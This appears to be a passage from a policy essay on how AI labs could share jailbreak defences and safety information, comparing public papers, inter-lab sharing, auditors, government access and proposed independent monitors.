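Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety standards organisation that would raise the question again. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that it is modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Unlike the planned organisation, FINRA answers to a federal agency.

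A standards body could do much to spread good defences, for example by requiring every member to pass the same jailbreak tests. But its founders could write standards that only they can afford to meet. Publishing the standards, even without the test questions, would let smaller labs and regulators object.

### Who can check, adopt or leak a defence

A lab with a new defence can share it through several of these channels, which differ most in who can act on the information.

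| Channel | Who can check the defence | Who can adopt it | Who might leak it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public paper | Anyone, though outsiders without the operating details must test an imitation or query the service | Any developer, including small and foreign ones | Nobody has to, since attackers can read it |
| Delayed paper | The lab's own staff at first, then anyone | Any developer, after the delay | Staff and former staff, until publication |
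| Sharing among labs | Safety teams at the member companies | Members only | Staff at every member company |
| Auditor access | The auditor, as far as the contract allows | Nobody new | The auditor's staff |
| Government access | Officials and government testers, if they have the skills | Nobody directly, though officials can turn what they learn into standards | Officials, contractors, and anyone who breaks into their systems |

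An auditor can examine operating details that would be dangerous to publish, such as Heron's threshold and its results in each language. An audit is therefore a better check on the deployed system than a paper, because the lab may have changed the design since the paper was written. But the lab chooses and pays its auditor, and an auditor who hopes to be rehired may be gentler than a graduate student trying to build a reputation by breaking Heron. Auditors also usually cannot warn other labs that may be making the same mistake, and those who work for several labs will find it hard to forget one client's methods while examining another's.

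The EU can demand documents from labs, but in the United States many labs share information voluntarily with the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes such exchanges as often informal and shaped by what both sides find useful. A lab that shares voluntarily can stop if it fears that officials will use the information against it, as it might after what happened to Fable 5. Meserole also asked for clarity about when the public could obtain information that a company had volunteered. California settled this for its own reports by exempting them from public-records requests.

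The government's procedures can be secret too. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which the administration kept confidential. In a letter that September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaigners urged the president to release it. The case for releasing the framework is stronger than the case for publishing the defences themselves. An attacker gains little from knowing which tests officials run or how long a review takes, but outsiders cannot judge whether the review would catch a weak safeguard without that information.

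Some legislators want a check that a lab cannot refuse or choose for itself. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Californian proposals unveiled in November include independent monitors for AI labs. A monitor who could see a lab's operating details every day would know far more than a yearly auditor. Legislators would still have to decide whether a monitor who found the same flaw at two labs could tell a third lab about it.
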